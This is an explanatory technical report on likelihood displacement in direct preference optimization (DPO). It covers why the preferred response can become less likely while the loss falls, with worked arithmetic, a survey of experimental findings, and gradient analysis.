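# Likelihood displacement: why preferred responses become less likely in DPO training

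## What DPO trains, and what likelihood displacement means

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains language models on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another AI system has judged better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Developers of open models quickly adopted DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the recent models trained with DPO, and considers it a way to get a solid model, though not the best one.

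Likelihood displacement is a side effect of DPO training in which the model becomes less likely to produce the preferred response even as the loss falls as intended. Researchers have observed it in many models and have proposed a range of remedies. The DPO loss function and some arithmetic are enough to show why it can happen.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and whatever the response contains so far, a neural network computes a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. The model also stores one list of the same length for every token in its vocabulary, and these lists are the rows of the unembedding matrix W. The inner product of a token's row with h is that token's score, or logit. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing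 by the total:

P(next token is v) = exp(W_v · h) / Σ_u exp(W_u · h)

Because of the division, the probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so no token can gain unless others lose.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly with length, so a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. The log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of that product, is easier to work with. It equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, about −10.5 in this example. Log-probabilities are at most zero, and a drop of 0.69 means the response has become half as likely.

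Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO. They collect prompts with responses worth imitating and train the model to minimise the negative log-probability of each response, so the SFT loss on a response goes down exactly when that response becomes more likely. The DPO loss doesn't track the likelihood of any single response in this way.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

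A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. "Chosen" only means better than the other response, so both may be good or both bad. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the SFT model generates the two responses and human annotators pick one. Data sampled from the model about to be trained is on-policy (a model is called a "policy" in reinforcement learning). Off-policy data comes from other models, people or an existing dataset.

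Current preference data includes responses from the model being tuned and from other models. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the 2024 Tülu 3 work favoured including some responses from the model being tuned. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones. This approach assumes that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

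DPO needs two copies of the model. One copy trains. The other, the reference model, stays frozen, and it is normally the SFT model from which training starts. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the training copy gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. The log-ratio of a response is

ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)

and it records how far training has moved that response's log-probability, up or down. The margin is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. For a single pair, the DPO loss is

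loss = −ln σ(β × margin), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training minimises the average of this over all pairs. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Its output here is a predicted probability that a judge would pick y⁺ over y⁻. The log-ratio times β goes by the name of implicit reward, since it plays the part that a separate scoring model plays in RLHF.

The developer sets the constant β, which controls how far the model has to move from the reference. The larger β is, the smaller the margin needed to bring the loss close to zero, and the closer the model stays to the reference. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero. Since σ(0) is one half, the loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.693, for any β.

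Regrouping the four terms of the margin shows what the loss ignores:

margin = (ln π(y⁺|x) − ln π(y⁻|x)) − (ln π_ref(y⁺|x) − ln π_ref(y⁻|x))

The second bracket is computed from the frozen model and never changes. The first is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses. Multiplying both probabilities by one half, or by one thousandth, changes neither this difference nor the loss. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this under-specification, because the loss specifies how the difference should change but not how either response's probability should. They point out that the difference can also grow while both responses become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected response is something the model should never produce.

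The original DPO paper describes the update in two ways. In the introduction, Rafailov and colleagues write that it increases the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, which is what the loss rewards. Later, when explaining the gradient, they write that it increases the likelihood of chosen responses and decreases the likelihood of rejected ones. The two parts of the gradient have these effects when taken separately, but the combined update may not have both.

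### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.40 and the rejected one 0.10, the starting values that *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses to map the loss. All other possible responses share the remaining 0.50. Suppose also that β is 1, and that training lowers the chosen response's probability to 0.20 and the rejected one's to 0.005.

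The chosen response's log-ratio is ln(0.20/0.40), or −0.69, and the rejected response's is ln(0.005/0.10), or −3.00. The margin has therefore risen from 0 to 2.30, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.095. Training has succeeded by the only measure DPO optimises, even though the chosen response is half as likely as before. The rejected response is a twentieth as likely, and the total probability of all other responses has grown from 0.50 to 0.795.

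The last row of the table adds a second outcome, the one a developer would presumably have hoped for.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Margin | Loss (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, chosen response falls | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.795 | 2.30 | 0.095 |
| After training, chosen response rises | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2.30 | 0.095 |

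In both trained models the chosen response is 40 times as likely as the rejected one, compared with 4 times in the reference model, so the loss is the same for the second and third rows. Which of the two models training produces depends on how the model's parameters link the probabilities of different responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also notes that two models can improve the same objective while redistributing probability in substantially different ways.

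A β of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Cho and colleagues give 0.1 as a common setting, and at that value the same change in probabilities would lower the loss only to 0.585. Reaching 0.095 would take a margin of 23, so the ratio between the two responses' probabilities would have to grow by a factor of about ten billion. That seems implausible for one-word answers, but over several hundred tokens it is a modest shift per token, and it leaves a lot of room for both log-probabilities to move.

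### The definition of displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term likelihood displacement and gave it a formal definition. Take a model before and after training on a preference dataset D, and require that the loss on D is lower afterwards. Write π_init and π_fin for the two models. Displacement has occurred for the dataset if the average log-probability of the chosen responses went down:

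(1/|D|) Σ ln π_fin(y⁺|x) < (1/|D|) Σ ln π_init(y⁺|x)

where |D| is the number of pairs and the sum runs over all of them. Displacement has occurred for a single pair if ln π_fin(y⁺|x) < ln π_init(y⁺|x). The condition on the loss matters, because it rules out training that simply failed.

The dataset version is an average, so it can hide what happens to individual pairs. For example, if the chosen response gains 1 unit of log-probability in nine pairs and loses 20 in a tenth, the average change is −1.1. Displacement has then occurred for the dataset, although nine of the ten chosen responses became more likely. The average can also rise while a few pairs are badly displaced. Long responses tend to affect the average more, since their log-probabilities sum over more tokens.

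The definition does not include the rejected response. When DPO trains on a single pair by itself, a lower loss means a larger margin, so if the chosen response's log-probability fell, the rejected response's fell further. DPO normally starts from the reference model, so a pair is displaced exactly when its chosen response has a negative implicit reward, which standard DPO code already computes.

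Definitions of displacement vary somewhat. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) closely follows Razin and colleagues, defining it as a fall in the chosen response's absolute probability while its relative probability rises. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) use "probability displacement" for a stronger condition, the tendency of both responses' probabilities to approach zero. A fall in the chosen response's probability from 0.40 to 0.20 is displacement in the first sense, but counts in the second only as a step toward zero. This report uses the weaker definition from here on.

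Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they say the same thing in other words, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, for instance opposite in meaning. In the worked example, if the prompt asks for help with a crime and the chosen response is a refusal, the extra 0.295 could go to politer refusals, which would be benign, or to instructions for the crime, which would be catastrophic.

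Telling benign from catastrophic displacement requires judging responses that no annotator labelled, and neither term covers responses that fall between "about as good" and "substantially worse". The difficulty of judging them depends on the task. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, so probability that leaves one may well move to another. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, and Razin and colleagues observe that almost any displacement on them is catastrophic.

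### A different failure: the wrong ranking

Displacement is easy to confuse with another DPO failure, in which the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) studies this failure using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which π(y⁺|x) is at least as large as π(y⁻|x).

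Displacement and wrong ranking can occur separately. In the worked example, the chosen response was displaced but still ranked correctly, with a final probability of 0.20 against 0.005 for the rejected one. If the reference model instead starts with the wrong ranking, 0.10 for the chosen response and 0.40 for the rejected one, and training moves them to 0.15 and 0.20, the chosen response has become more likely, so there is no displacement. The ranking is still wrong, although the margin is 1.10 and the loss (again with β = 1) has dropped to 0.288.

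Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. In this example, c is ln 4 and β is 1, so the threshold is 0.223. The threshold falls quickly as the reference model's error grows. With β at 0.1 and c at 50, the loss must be below 0.007.

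In practice, training seldom gets that far. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had initially ranked wrongly. Rankings are wrong partly because of length. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are below one, so longer responses tend to get lower probabilities, and chosen responses are usually longer. Dividing log-probabilities by length does not fix the problem. On one validation set, the DPO-trained model Zephyr 7B ranked 42% of pairs correctly without that correction and 54% with it.

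Razin and colleagues treat the two failures as distinct, and report that in their displacement experiments the chosen response usually remained more likely than the rejected one. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) separate them theoretically in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They study how often training shifts the ratio between the two responses in the right direction relative to the reference model, or equivalently, how often the margin is positive. They note that a positive margin does not imply that the chosen response is now more likely than the rejected one, and that both responses can lose probability even when the margin is positive. A developer who tracks only the share of pairs with a positive margin would count both of the examples above as successes. Detecting displacement requires tracking the log-probability of the chosen responses.

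## What training curves show, and under which conditions

### The first reports

Three papers from April 2024 plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses during DPO training, and each shows both falling in at least one run. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset of human comparisons. When they ran SFT before DPO, the log-ratios of both responses dropped below zero while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the chosen responses' log-ratios stayed above zero.

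Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tracked held-out responses in two training runs, and the chosen responses moved in opposite directions. The first run used Pythia 1.4B and prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training. The reference model wrote both responses in each pair, and both became less likely. The second run used Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, a large dataset of responses by many different models. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since UltraFeedback may pair a GPT-4 response with a GPT-3.5 one, and to the model being large enough to raise one response's likelihood while lowering the other's. They may be right, but these two runs can't confirm it because they differ in model, size and dataset.

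In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat, the largest model in these early reports, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They had the model write 30 solutions to each problem, added the human-written solution to the correct ones, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Under plain DPO, the correct solutions became less likely as training went on. With an NLL term in the loss, they became more likely, and the model solved more problems. The fall under plain DPO can therefore also occur in large models and on tasks where responses are objectively correct or incorrect.

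The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can also rise together. Tajwar et al. and Pang et al. each observed this when they ran SFT on the chosen responses alone. The DPO runs in both papers lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses.

### Later measurements

By February 2026, Pipano and colleagues could cite eleven papers for the effect. Most of the papers discussed here show the fall as a curve, without a figure for its size. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) gives figures for GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The mean log-probability of the chosen responses was −247.2 after one pass over the data, −280.5 after 100 passes and −308.3 after 1,000. The drop of 33.3 between the first and hundredth passes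 makes a typical chosen response about 300 trillion times less likely. A 100-token response would become that much less likely if each token lost a little over a quarter of its probability.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, tested whether the fall extends beyond the training pairs. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch (one pass over the data) and compared the distribution of log-probabilities on the test set before and after. Before DPO, most preferred and rejected responses had log-probabilities near the top of the range. Afterwards that peak was much smaller, some lower ranges held more responses, and the average over the whole test set had fallen. The model had become less likely to produce good responses it had never trained on, which suggests that the fall is not just a quirk of fitting the training texts. Tajwar and colleagues had already seen the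 same effect with Pythia 1.4B.

Yang and colleagues also report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity on the chosen test responses was 18.996 after DPO and 4.475 after training with their own method, which pushes down less on the rejected response. The typical token therefore had a probability of about 0.05 in the first model and 0.22 in the second. These figures compare two trained models, so they don't measure how far DPO moved the model from its starting point.

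This result also weakens the explanation that Tajwar and colleagues gave for their Mistral run. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are about the same size, and both went through SFT on the same collection of conversations before training on UltraFeedback. Yet the likelihood of the chosen responses rose in one case and fell in the other, so the choice of dataset alone does not determine the direction.

The table lists these runs alongside two others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked six small models on two datasets. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a curve in which the likelihood of the chosen response rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of the rejected response fell throughout.

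| Source | Model before DPO | Preference data | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, with SFT | TL;DR | Falls |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, no SFT | TL;DR | Stays above its starting value |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | AlpacaFarm | Falls (held-out data) |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Mistral 7B, with SFT | UltraFeedback | Rises (held-out data) |
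| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K solutions | Falls |
| Ren and Sutherland | Pythia 410M to 2.8B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and 1.8B, with SFT | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback | Falls |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, with SFT | UltraFeedback | Falls (test data) |
| *Stable Preference Optimization* | Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | Probe set | Rises slowly, then falls |
| Sasaki and Sato | GPT-2 Medium, no SFT | 100 HH-RLHF pairs | −247.2 to −308.3 |

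### What makes the fall larger or smaller

The best-supported factor is SFT on the chosen responses. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on the same pairs from two starting points, and the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell more when the model had first gone through SFT on them. Ren and Sutherland found that the decline gets worse the longer SFT lasts. Part of the reason is that SFT raises the probability of the chosen responses first, which leaves it further to fall. In one of Ren and Sutherland's runs, SFT raised their average log-probability from about −130 to −90, so DPO could lower it by up to 40 and still leave the responses no less likely than before SFT. A developer who measures only from the reference model would miss that earlier gain.

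Longer training also makes the chosen responses even less likely. In the GPT-2 run, their probability was still falling between the 100th and the 1,000th pass, though far more slowly per pass than before. The Qwen2.5 curve suggests that stopping early can even change whether their probability ends up higher or lower than it started.

The evidence on how the number of training samples matters is less clear. Tajwar and colleagues used IPO, a close relative of DPO, to train a model on a toy problem with one-token prompts, ten-token responses and a 100-token vocabulary. With few prompts, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With more prompts, both became less likely, and the probability went to responses outside the dataset. They interpret this as a sign that a model of limited capacity can't fit every pair separately. Yet a small dataset doesn't always prevent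 the problem. Chosen responses also became less likely when Sasaki and Sato trained on only 100 pairs, and when Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt.

Most measurements run against Ren and Sutherland's argument that on-policy data should help. They reason that the worst side effects come from pushing down responses to which the model already assigns low probability, which they say is more often the case for responses written by someone else. The AlpacaFarm and GSM8K pairs came largely from the model itself, yet the chosen responses became less likely. When Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, the chosen responses became less likely with pairs that the models had generated and more likely with pairs from other models. These results don't show that on-policy data is harmful, because two responses from one model also tend to resemble each other,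 and that similarity could be the cause. Most of the self-generated pairs in the refusal experiment contained two refusals, while every pair from other models contained a refusal and a non-refusal. A fair test would vary the origin of the pairs while holding the similarity within each pair fixed.

Another possible factor is how good the chosen response is relative to other possible responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, in a single DPO step, a response gains likelihood if its true probability of winning a comparison exceeds the probability implied by the current model. At the start of training, the model implies a probability of one half for every pair. A mediocre response that was chosen over a worse one but would lose most other comparisons should therefore become less likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because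 correct solutions in the GSM8K data never lose a comparison, and they also became less likely.

There is more theory than measurement on the effect of β. DPO multiplies each pair's update by β × σ(−β × margin). When the margin is zero, this factor equals β/2, so a larger β makes the first updates larger. As the margin grows, a larger β also makes the updates shrink sooner. At a margin of 10, the factor is about 0.027 for β = 0.1 and 0.00005 for β = 1. A small β therefore keeps both log-probabilities moving for longer, which should allow the preferred response's log-probability to fall further.

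The learning rate seems to matter little within the range that Razin and colleagues tried, as they found similar results at 5 × 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports a wider search, over 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps, for an agent that handles customer-service tasks. Across these, the sign of the chosen response's log-ratio was a better guide to which version of the model to keep than the margin or the accuracy. The sign could only be useful if it differed between versions, so changing these three settings was presumably enough to turn a fall in the chosen response's likelihood into a rise.

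### The argument that a fall should be expected

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline follows from how developers choose the reference model. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions p and q over the same set of responses,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. To see why it can't be negative, note that ln z is never larger than z − 1. Hence −KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)) is at most Σ (q(y) − p(y)), and this last sum is zero because both distributions add up to one.

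Now let p be the reference model and q the model in training. If the reference model generates many responses to a prompt, their average log-ratio is

average of [ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref‖π)

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the average difference between their log-probabilities on the reference model's own output is zero. Any change to the trained model's probabilities makes this average negative, because the reference model gives its own output a higher average log-probability than any other model can.

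The argument so far covers everything the reference model might write, good or bad. Whether it also applies to chosen responses depends on SFT. The original DPO paper recommends running SFT on the chosen responses when no suitable reference model exists. If this works perfectly, the reference model generates responses with the same frequencies as in the chosen data, so the average log-ratio of the chosen responses equals −KL(π_ref‖π). This average is zero at the start of DPO training and can't rise above zero afterward.

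The earlier worked example shows why the last step needs its condition. One trained model halved the chosen response's probability, and the other doubled it. If we treat everything besides the two responses as a single outcome, the average log-ratio, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is −0.34 for the first model and −0.39 for the second. Both averages are negative, as they must be, but the model that made the chosen response more likely has the lower average.

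On-policy pairs give a weaker result. If the reference model generates both responses and a judge then labels them, each pair consists of two ordinary draws from the reference model. The inequality applies to the average over both, and a little algebra separates them:

average chosen log-ratio = ½ × average margin − KL(π_ref‖π)

average rejected log-ratio = −½ × average margin − KL(π_ref‖π)

Rejected responses must become less likely on average whenever the average margin is positive, but chosen responses do so only if the divergence exceeds half the average margin. The divergence is unlikely to be that large early in training, because the margin grows in proportion to the change in the model while the divergence grows with the square of that change. The chosen responses should therefore become more likely at first and may become less likely later. The Qwen2.5 curve has this shape, though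 the derivation applies to it only if the reference model generated the response pairs.

Tajwar and colleagues object that the reference model rarely matches the distribution of chosen responses perfectly. In a typical pipeline it generates both responses, so it can't match the chosen ones alone. Even after SFT on chosen responses, a neural network may not reproduce their distribution exactly. They add that the likelihood of the chosen response often falls even without a perfect match, and conclude that several factors contribute, including the amount of data, the similarity of the two responses and the model's capacity.

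The average over a training set can also differ from the average over all possible responses. A dataset may contain only one chosen response per prompt, out of the vast number that the reference model could write. A model could memorise those responses and raise the likelihood of every one, while the average over fresh responses fell. The inequality therefore applies more directly to held-out responses than to the training pairs that most curves track. The AlpacaFarm run comes closest to the inequality's conditions because it used on-policy pairs and held-out measurements. Even there, the inequality requires only that the average over chosen and rejected responses together falls, so it does not by itself explain why the chosen responses fell too.

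The argument also doesn't tell us how large the divergence will be. It holds equally for a divergence of 0.01 and one of 60, so it can't distinguish a harmless drift from the collapse in the GPT-2 run. It explains why a slightly negative log-ratio after SFT is no sign of a fault, but not why the chosen response sometimes loses so much likelihood.

### Falls without SFT

If the starting model has had no SFT, the chosen responses are usually not typical of its output, and the inequality allows their probability to rise or fall. The Pythia 2.8B run without SFT is consistent with this, since its chosen log-ratios stayed positive. However, Razin and colleagues saw the chosen response's probability fall in base models, which have had no SFT, when they trained on one prompt with one-token responses such as "Yes" and "No". In six combinations of model and response pair, the chosen token's probability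 dropped by 0.10 to 0.99.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Razin and colleagues report the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two training steps. Their tables of the tokens that gained most show that the base models gave the chosen token little probability at first, and that this probability rose sharply within a few steps, then fell some or all of the way back. After 100 steps, in five of the six combinations, the chosen token was still among the three biggest gainers in every run, with average gains between 0.46 and 0.99. The reported drops are falls from a peak, and a comparison of the model before and after the 100 steps would not count them as displacement. They show that the DPO loss can make a chosen response less likely during training without SFT, but not that the response ends up less likely than it was at the start.

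The GPT-2 run is stronger evidence on that point. Sasaki and Sato used the pretrained model as both starting point and reference and trained on full-length responses. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 between the first pass and the last. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than any developer would run, but more than half of the drop had occurred by the hundredth. SFT on the chosen responses makes the drop larger and easier to predict, but the drop can happen without it.

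## Why the loss keeps pushing the rejected response down

Raising the chosen response's log-probability reduces the DPO loss exactly as much as lowering the rejected response's by the same amount, because both widen the margin equally. Starting from the derivatives of the loss, several papers nevertheless argue that training favours lowering the rejected response's log-probability.

### The two derivatives

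Write p for the probability of the chosen response, q for that of the rejected one, and w for β × σ(−β × margin), the factor that multiplies each pair's update. A small increase in the margin lowers the loss by w times that increase. Since the margin contains ln p and −ln q, and the derivative of ln p is 1/p,

∂loss/∂p = −w / p

∂loss/∂q = w / q

The loss therefore falls when p rises and when q falls. Dividing the size of one derivative by the other cancels w:

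|∂loss/∂p| / |∂loss/∂q| = q / p

If the rejected response is already less likely than the preferred one, the loss is more sensitive to a change in q than to an equal change in p, and the imbalance widens as q shrinks. In the worked example with β = 1, p fell from 0.40 to 0.20 and q from 0.10 to 0.005. The size of the derivative with respect to p fell from 1.25 to 0.45, while that for q grew from 5 to 18. Cho and colleagues draw a contour map of the loss from the same starting values, and the loss is lowest along the edge where q is close to zero, almost regardless of p.

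Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, based a theory of DPO's failures on this ratio. As q approaches zero with p fixed and β below 1, the derivative with respect to p vanishes in proportion to q^β, while the derivative with respect to q grows without limit, in proportion to q^(β−1). From this they derive the three Ds of their title: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of training into only suppressing that response, and a dispersion of probability onto responses outside the dataset. They argue that once training has little direct effect on the chosen response, its likelihood tends to fall along with the rejected one's, because the two responses share many tokens.

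### What the experiments measured

Yan and colleagues first tested this on a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12. Over 2,000 passes through the data, the chosen responses gained probability early on and then lost it, while the unseen responses gained probability. The probability of the rejected responses fell by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

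Yan and colleagues then lowered some starting probabilities to 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. The side effects were mildest when both responses started at 0.12, which they think is because a likely response takes longer to reach the tiny probabilities at which the derivative becomes very large. They acknowledge that the toy model exaggerates the effects, since it trains on the same few pairs thousands of times, while a real DPO run typically makes one pass over its data.

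The full-scale experiments used mathematics problems and two versions of Baichuan2, with 13 and 33 billion parameters. For on-policy pairs, the 33B model wrote eight solutions per problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For off-policy pairs, either the chosen response was the dataset's own solution or an older Qwen model wrote the rejected one. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token after DPO, and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. Before DPO, GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the 13B model's answers and 44.5% of the 33B model's.

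| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 13B: full marks | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected | 33B: full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 33B | Baichuan2 33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1% | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9% | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2 33B | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3% | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
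| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8% | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

The rejected response lost probability in all eight runs, and in seven of them its probability moved further than that of the chosen response. These results fit the theory, but the others fit it badly. The theory attributes the fall of the chosen response to a rapid fall of the rejected one, yet the chosen response lost probability only in the two runs in the top row, where the rejected response fell least. Those two runs also produced the best test results. Rejected responses that were initially unlikely did not reliably fall faster, either. For the 13B model, the largest drop was in solutions by Baichuan2, which initially had a much higher probability under that model than Qwen's did.

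Yan and colleagues also recorded the derivatives during the on-policy run. The derivative for the rejected response grew, while the one for the chosen response barely changed. This is weak confirmation, because the rejected response's derivative, w/q, must grow whenever q shrinks proportionally faster than w.

### The asymmetry depends on the coordinates

A training algorithm can't adjust p and q directly. It adjusts the model's parameters, and the probabilities change as a result. Probabilities are only one possible set of coordinates for describing that change. In terms of log-probabilities, the derivatives are

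∂loss/∂(ln p) = −w

∂loss/∂(ln q) = w

and the asymmetry has gone. The two descriptions are consistent. At the start of the worked example, lowering q by 0.001 reduces the loss four times as much as raising p by 0.001, but 0.001 is 1% of q and only 0.25% of p. A 1% change in either probability has the same effect.

The parameters decide which description matters for training. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, that is, the list of derivatives with respect to each of them. The rejected response contributes (w/q) × ∇q to the gradient of the loss. Since ∇q equals q × ∇ln q, the factor 1/q cancels, and the same happens with p. The whole gradient is

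∇loss = −w × (∇ln p − ∇ln q)

which is also the form that Cho and colleagues give. Both responses have the same weight w, however rare the rejected one becomes. The exploding number in the theory of Yan and colleagues always multiplies another number that shrinks just as fast.

They largely concede this in their appendix, where they differentiate with respect to the logits and find that the gradients from the two responses have the same scale. They maintain that the three effects still appear when the model generates whole sequences, but give no derivation for that case.

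A small asymmetry remains in the gradients with respect to the logits. If a token has probability s, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − s. Suppose the two responses have already diverged, and the next token has a probability of 0.40 in the chosen response and 0.10 in the rejected one. The factors are 0.6 and 0.9, so the rejected token's logit is pushed 1.5 times as hard. If the probabilities later drop to 0.20 and 0.005, the factors become 0.8 and 0.995, and the ratio falls to 1.24. Over the same change, the ratio of the derivatives with respect to probability rises from 4 to 40.

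The same objection applies to Yan and colleagues' comparison with RLHF. They show that the loss for training a separate reward model has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two rewards, and they give this as a reason for RLHF's better results. But the DPO loss has the same property with respect to its implicit rewards. The difference is that a reward model can give a response a lower score without changing what any model writes, whereas in DPO, lowering the score means lowering the model's probability of writing the response.

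Two asymmetries remain after a change of coordinates. One comes from tokens that the model is already nearly certain of, which contribute little to the gradient because 1 − s is close to zero. If SFT has made the chosen response's tokens very likely, and the rejected response contains more surprising ones, the rejected response can contribute more. This imbalance is limited because, at any one position, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the vector of logits has a length of at most √2.

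The other asymmetry is that log-probabilities cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. In the worked example, the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.40, so it can add at most 0.92 to the margin. With β at 0.1, matching that example's final loss takes 23 units of margin, and at least 22 of them have to come from the rejected response. A long chosen response with a log-probability of −90 could in principle add 90, but only if the model came to write that exact text almost every time it saw the prompt. Making the rejected text rarer faces no comparable obstacle.

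### Why the push has no natural end

At any finite margin, σ(β × margin) is below 1, so the loss on the pair is above zero and a larger margin would always lower it. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains this by treating DPO as a classification method. The classifier predicts the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one, and training moves this prediction toward a label. In DPO the label is always 1, which means that the chosen response is certain to win.

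The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO uses to model preferences, allows for a response that beats a slightly worse one in, say, 10 comparisons out of 11. If a dataset contained all 11 verdicts, the average loss would reach its minimum when β × margin equals ln 10, and any further growth of the margin would raise the loss. But preference datasets usually contain only one verdict per pair, so a narrow win and an overwhelming one get the same label. In both cases, the loss keeps falling as the margin goes to infinity.

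The updates get smaller as the margin grows, but slowly. With β at 0.1, the factor σ(−β × margin), which weights each pair's gradient, is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 20 and 0.007 at a margin of 50. At a margin of 20, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of nearly 500 million, yet the pair still has about a quarter of its initial weight. If the gradients of the two log-probabilities stayed the same, the margin would eventually grow with the logarithm of training time, gaining about 23 with every tenfold increase in the number of steps. Developers commonly train with Adam, an optimisation algorithm that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. When the weights of all pairs shrink together, Adam partly compensates, so training slows down less than it would from the shrinking weights alone.

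Pipano and colleagues tracked individual chosen responses through four epochs of training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR with β at 0.01, so the factor is still 0.38 at a margin of 50. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, only 35.57% did. Chosen responses can therefore recover, at least for a time, even while the loss keeps pushing the margin up.

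A softer label gives the margin a finite target but doesn't keep the chosen response likely. In an example adapted from Asadi and colleagues, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, β is 1, and the label is 10/11 instead of 1. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, which is true of probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 but also of 0.001 and 0.00005.

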